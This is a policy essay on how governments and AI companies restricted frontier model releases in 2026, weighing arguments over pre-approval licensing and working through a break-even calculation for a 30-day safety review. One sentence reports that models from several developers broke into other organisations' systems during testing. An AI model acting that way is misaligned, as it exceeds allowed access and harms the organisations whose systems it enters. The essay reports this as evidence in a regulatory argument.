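When a company or government worried about a model in 2026, it usually restricted access instead of refusing release outright. The first prominent case was Claude Mythos Preview. In April, Anthropic said it would not release the model publicly yet, because its tests showed that the model could find and exploit weaknesses in software throughout the economy. Anthropic gave access to a small group of companies, including Amazon and Google, to help them improve their defences.

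A release like this makes the benefit question much easier to answer. The partners can count the weaknesses they find and repair, and compare the totals with what their engineers found using older tools. They learn little about what the model would do for a teacher or an accountant, which the release isn't meant to test.

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. De Mooy (2026) says in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the shutdown lasted 19 days and affected customers who had no warning that officials could switch off an important supplier. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview, which it said the government had requested. The administration cleared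 the model for general release around 8 July.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages in September, starting with a limited set of organisations. The version it then offered more widely refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI gave only a small group of testers the full cyber capabilities. This restricts a dangerous use without withholding the whole model, so most customers lose little.

These releases look like the two-stage permit that Guerreiro and his coauthors recommend, with a limited trial before general sale. But nobody published beforehand which findings would lead to a wider release of GPT-5.6 and which would prevent it. De Mooy adds that roughly 100 organisations had access to restricted models and that the government hadn't said how it chose them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials learned anything from the 12 days or so of restricted access to GPT-5.6, or whether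 the restriction only delayed the model for customers.

### Should a government have to approve each model?

Before the June order, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying a stronger rule, under which advanced AI would have to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. Such a rule would require approval before deployment and, like most of the gates above, would test only safety.

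In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist known for his history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a rule that requires a minimum of experiments and makes a licence depend on them. They think a simple copy of drug approval would fit advanced AI poorly. A drug in the pharmacy is the same molecule as the drug in the trial, but companies fine-tune AI models, connect them to tools and build them into other products, so it is hard to say exactly what an official has approved. Nobody can list all the harms or estimate their odds. The harms may also spread beyond the user, and responsibility is divided among everyone who trains, adapts and sells the system.

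Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work for AI. They expect better tests, and experience with lighter forms of regulation, to solve some of these problems. Even now, requiring approval for AI would give companies much the same incentive to pay for tests that drug approval does.

Lyons (2026) argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that a drug's risks are bounded and measurable, while a language model's behaviour varies across a nearly infinite range of inputs. If developers can't even eliminate false statements from their own models, he says, a government safety certificate would offer false reassurance. He also expects the cost of approval to protect established companies from start-ups, as critics of such rules have long argued.

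He then praises Anthropic for finding the danger in Mythos through its own tests and holding the model back without being told to. That example weakens his first argument, because if a company can find through testing that a model is dangerous, a government could too, and neither has to certify the model as safe in every respect. The example does support his narrower claim that companies sometimes restrain themselves. But over the following months Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing, so self-restraint at release doesn't protect everyone.

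In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, Castro compares AI models to publications, which don't need prior approval under American law. The comparison is reasonable for a model that answers questions. It's less convincing for one that operates software by itself, because that model, unlike a book, can act on other computer systems, such as a hospital's.

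Castro also warns about delay, noting that US safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. A review that long would outlast the useful life of any current AI model and amount to a ban. But a 30-day review is about one-sixtieth as long as the shortest aircraft review, so the comparison has little bearing on the June order.

His strongest objection is that once companies need permission, officials will use their power to grant or refuse it for political ends. This became more plausible later, when the government imposed export controls on Anthropic during a legal fight with the company over military contracts. The controls may have been justified, as the Center for American Progress accepts, but outsiders cannot check.

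### A licence without a licensing law

Critics on both left and right think the United States now requires approval in practice. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that after the controls on Anthropic no company could treat a government request as optional. Adam Thierer, who advocates permissionless innovation, calls the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" in Nolan's report. Just Security adds that the administration couldn't lawfully have imposed a mandatory permit by this order, because it neither cited an existing law allowing one nor had a new law from Congress.

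Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described the approvals as "opaque, almost vibes-based" and said they had produced an almost complete moratorium on new releases, according to PYMNTS. If so, it was brief, because GPT-5.6 went on general release in July. His complaint about preparation remains more relevant. The government's testing centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, Associated Press reported. Castro wants Congress to strengthen this centre as an alternative to approval, but that would also depend on money that hasn't arrived.

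Several proposals would keep the review but require better evidence and clearer rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both influences the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside assessor to catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, since they already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. It also proposes that the government's standards institute publish criteria for trusted partners. The federation accepts that adding assessors would take more time and money.

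De Mooy concentrates on procedure. She would publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, much as export rules have published thresholds for encryption, but keep the detailed tests secret. A developer would get written reasons and could appeal. If the review deadline passed without a decision, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it.

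That last rule would put the burden of proof on the government after day 30. It's attractive when the likely harm is modest, because an overworked office couldn't block a model by doing nothing. But it seems too lenient when the possible harm is catastrophic, because a model could go on sale just because the testing centre was short of staff. For those few models, a better default might be to extend limited access automatically, with a deadline and a published reason.

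None of these proposals would require a developer to show that its model does some good.

### What is one more model worth?

Suppose an official did ask. A developer would probably begin with forecasts of what AI will add to the economy, and those differ enormously.

The economist Daron Acemoglu made one of the lowest well-known estimates of AI's economic benefits in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He used an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of work tasks, and assumed that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. With an average cost saving of about 14% on each, productivity would rise by roughly 0.66% in total over the decade. He put the gain in US output at around 1%, which is about $300 billion a year in an economy of $30 trillion. Goldman Sachs had forecast a 7% rise in world output over ten years, a percentage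 that would equal $2.1 trillion a year if applied to US output.

Acemoglu's figures are now mainly of historical interest. His cost savings came from experiments with early AI assistants, and his estimate that 23% of affected tasks are worth automating came from a study of computer vision. But his method shows why the forecasts differ so much. It multiplies the share of tasks affected, the share of those worth automating and the saving on each, so doubling all three makes the result eight times as large.

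Better knowledge of the technology wouldn't remove all the disagreement. Ezra Karger and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI specialists and practised forecasters what would happen to the US economy under slower and faster AI progress. The experts disagreed about economic growth even within the same scenario. An official who knew exactly what a new model can do could therefore still be unsure how large its benefits would be.

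The benefit relevant to a release decision is what the new model adds to the models that already exist, which a forecast for the whole field also doesn't measure. Suppose a programmer saves eight hours a week with her current model and would save nine with the new one. The new model's benefit to her is one hour a week, although its developer could truthfully advertise nine. If a still better model is due in six months, releasing this one saves her about 26 hours in total.

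A developer can estimate such an improvement for known uses, for example by randomly assigning 500 programmers to the old or new model and timing their work. The result would leave out slower effects, such as bugs that appear months later, and uses that nobody has tried. It would be a fair estimate of the minimum improvement, provided the developer didn't choose only the tasks on which the new model does best.

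### When a rival will release anyway

The baseline also depends on what competitors do. If another company is about to release an equally good model, blocking this one deprives users of very little. It may not prevent much harm either, because anyone with bad intentions can use the other model.

Companies have written this argument into their rules. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but only after confirming publicly that the risks had changed. Anthropic's current policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Castro applies the argument to countries, saying that restrictions on American companies would leave similar capabilities available from abroad.

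The argument that rivals would release a similar model anyway is often sound for a single decision, but every company can use it. If five developers each release a dangerous model because the other four would have done so, each thinks its own release made no difference, yet a common rule would have changed all five decisions. It is therefore fair for a company to include its rivals' behaviour in the baseline when deciding what to do, but much less fair for a government to do so when setting requirements for every company it can regulate.

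The argument also assumes that the rival's model is just as dangerous. When Anthropic held back Mythos, it apparently thought that defenders had some time to repair their software before other developers caught up. Even a three-month lead helps if defenders use it to make those repairs.

### A break-even calculation for a 30-day review

An official who can't forecast a model's benefits can still ask how much good a review would have to do to justify the delay. The numbers below are hypothetical.

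Suppose a new model would bring benefits of $100 billion a year beyond those of existing models, until a successor replaces it on a fixed date. A 30-day review costs users 30 days of those benefits. The model might also cause a catastrophe with losses of $10 trillion. The review breaks even when

cut in the chance of catastrophe = yearly benefit × (days of delay / 365) / loss

The delay costs $100 billion × 30/365, or about $8.2 billion. Dividing by $10 trillion gives 0.00082, so the review is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.08 percentage points.

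| Change to the example | Cost of the delay | Break-even cut in risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | $8.2 billion | 0.08 |
| 14-day delay | $3.8 billion | 0.04 |
| 90-day delay | $24.7 billion | 0.25 |
| Benefits of $10 billion a year | $0.8 billion | 0.008 |
| Benefits of $1 trillion a year | $82 billion | 0.82 |
| Loss of $1 trillion | $8.2 billion | 0.82 |
| Loss of $100 trillion | $8.2 billion | 0.008 |

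Industry and officials argued over whether to choose 14, 30 or 90 days, which changes the answer by a factor of about six. The estimates of the benefit and the loss matter more, because each could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

A review removes only part of the risk, because it won't catch everything. If it finds and fixes a quarter of the dangers, it breaks even when the model starts with a 0.33% chance of causing the catastrophe. Someone who puts that chance at 1% should support the review, since a quarter of 1% is three times the reduction needed, while someone who puts it at 0.01% should oppose even a perfect review. Nobody can measure such probabilities to within a tenth of a percentage point, so the calculation gives a clear answer only to people whose estimates are far from the break-even figure.

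A review can also last too long. If there is a 10% chance that officials hold the model for another 180 days without making it safer, the expected delay rises from 30 days to 48, and the break-even figure rises to 0.13 points. De Mooy's deadline would reduce the expected delay.

The example assumes that users lose the 30 days of benefits for good. If the successor is delayed by the same amount, and each model stays in use for a year, users get the same benefits 30 days later. At a discount rate of 4%, the delay then costs about $0.3 billion, and the break-even figure falls to 0.003 points. This second assumption is closer to the truth if the review delays the developer's next project. A review that limits employees' access to the model, as the US framework reportedly does, might well delay it.

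Rivals can raise or lower the break-even figure. Suppose there is a 50% chance that another company releases a similar model on the same day. If that model is as useful and as dangerous as this one, the review sacrifices half as much benefit and prevents half as much harm, so the figure stays at 0.08 points. If the rival's model is just as dangerous but ordinary customers can't easily use it, perhaps because their employers forbid foreign software, the review sacrifices as much benefit as before but prevents only half as much harm, so the figure doubles to 0.16 points.

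This calculation is about a delay, while a cost-benefit test would determine whether the model should be released at all. If the model stays in use for one year, its $100 billion of benefits exceed the expected loss as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 1%. At a 0.5% chance, the expected loss is $50 billion, so the model passes the cost-benefit test. But a review that removed a quarter of the danger would prevent $12.5 billion of expected loss and cost $8.2 billion, so it would be worth having even if nobody disputed the model's benefits. A developer who proves that its model will do more good than harm has therefore not shown that it should skip the safety test.

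Under this formula, as under any benefit test, companies gain by exaggerating. A company that claims benefits of $1 trillion instead of $100 billion makes the review look ten times harder to justify. Officials could limit this by using records, such as how much more customers paid for the company's last model than for the one before it, and what those customers stopped buying. Prices leave out a lot, including harm to outsiders, but they are harder to inflate than forecasts.

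Records would also help officials estimate the benefits of review. If they have reviewed 20 models and found a serious flaw in two, which the developers then fixed, they have at least a rough idea of what a review achieves. De Mooy asks the government to publish the number of models it reviews each year, how long each review takes and its outcome. Until it does, people outside the government can estimate what a 30-day delay might cost, but they have almost no evidence of its benefits.
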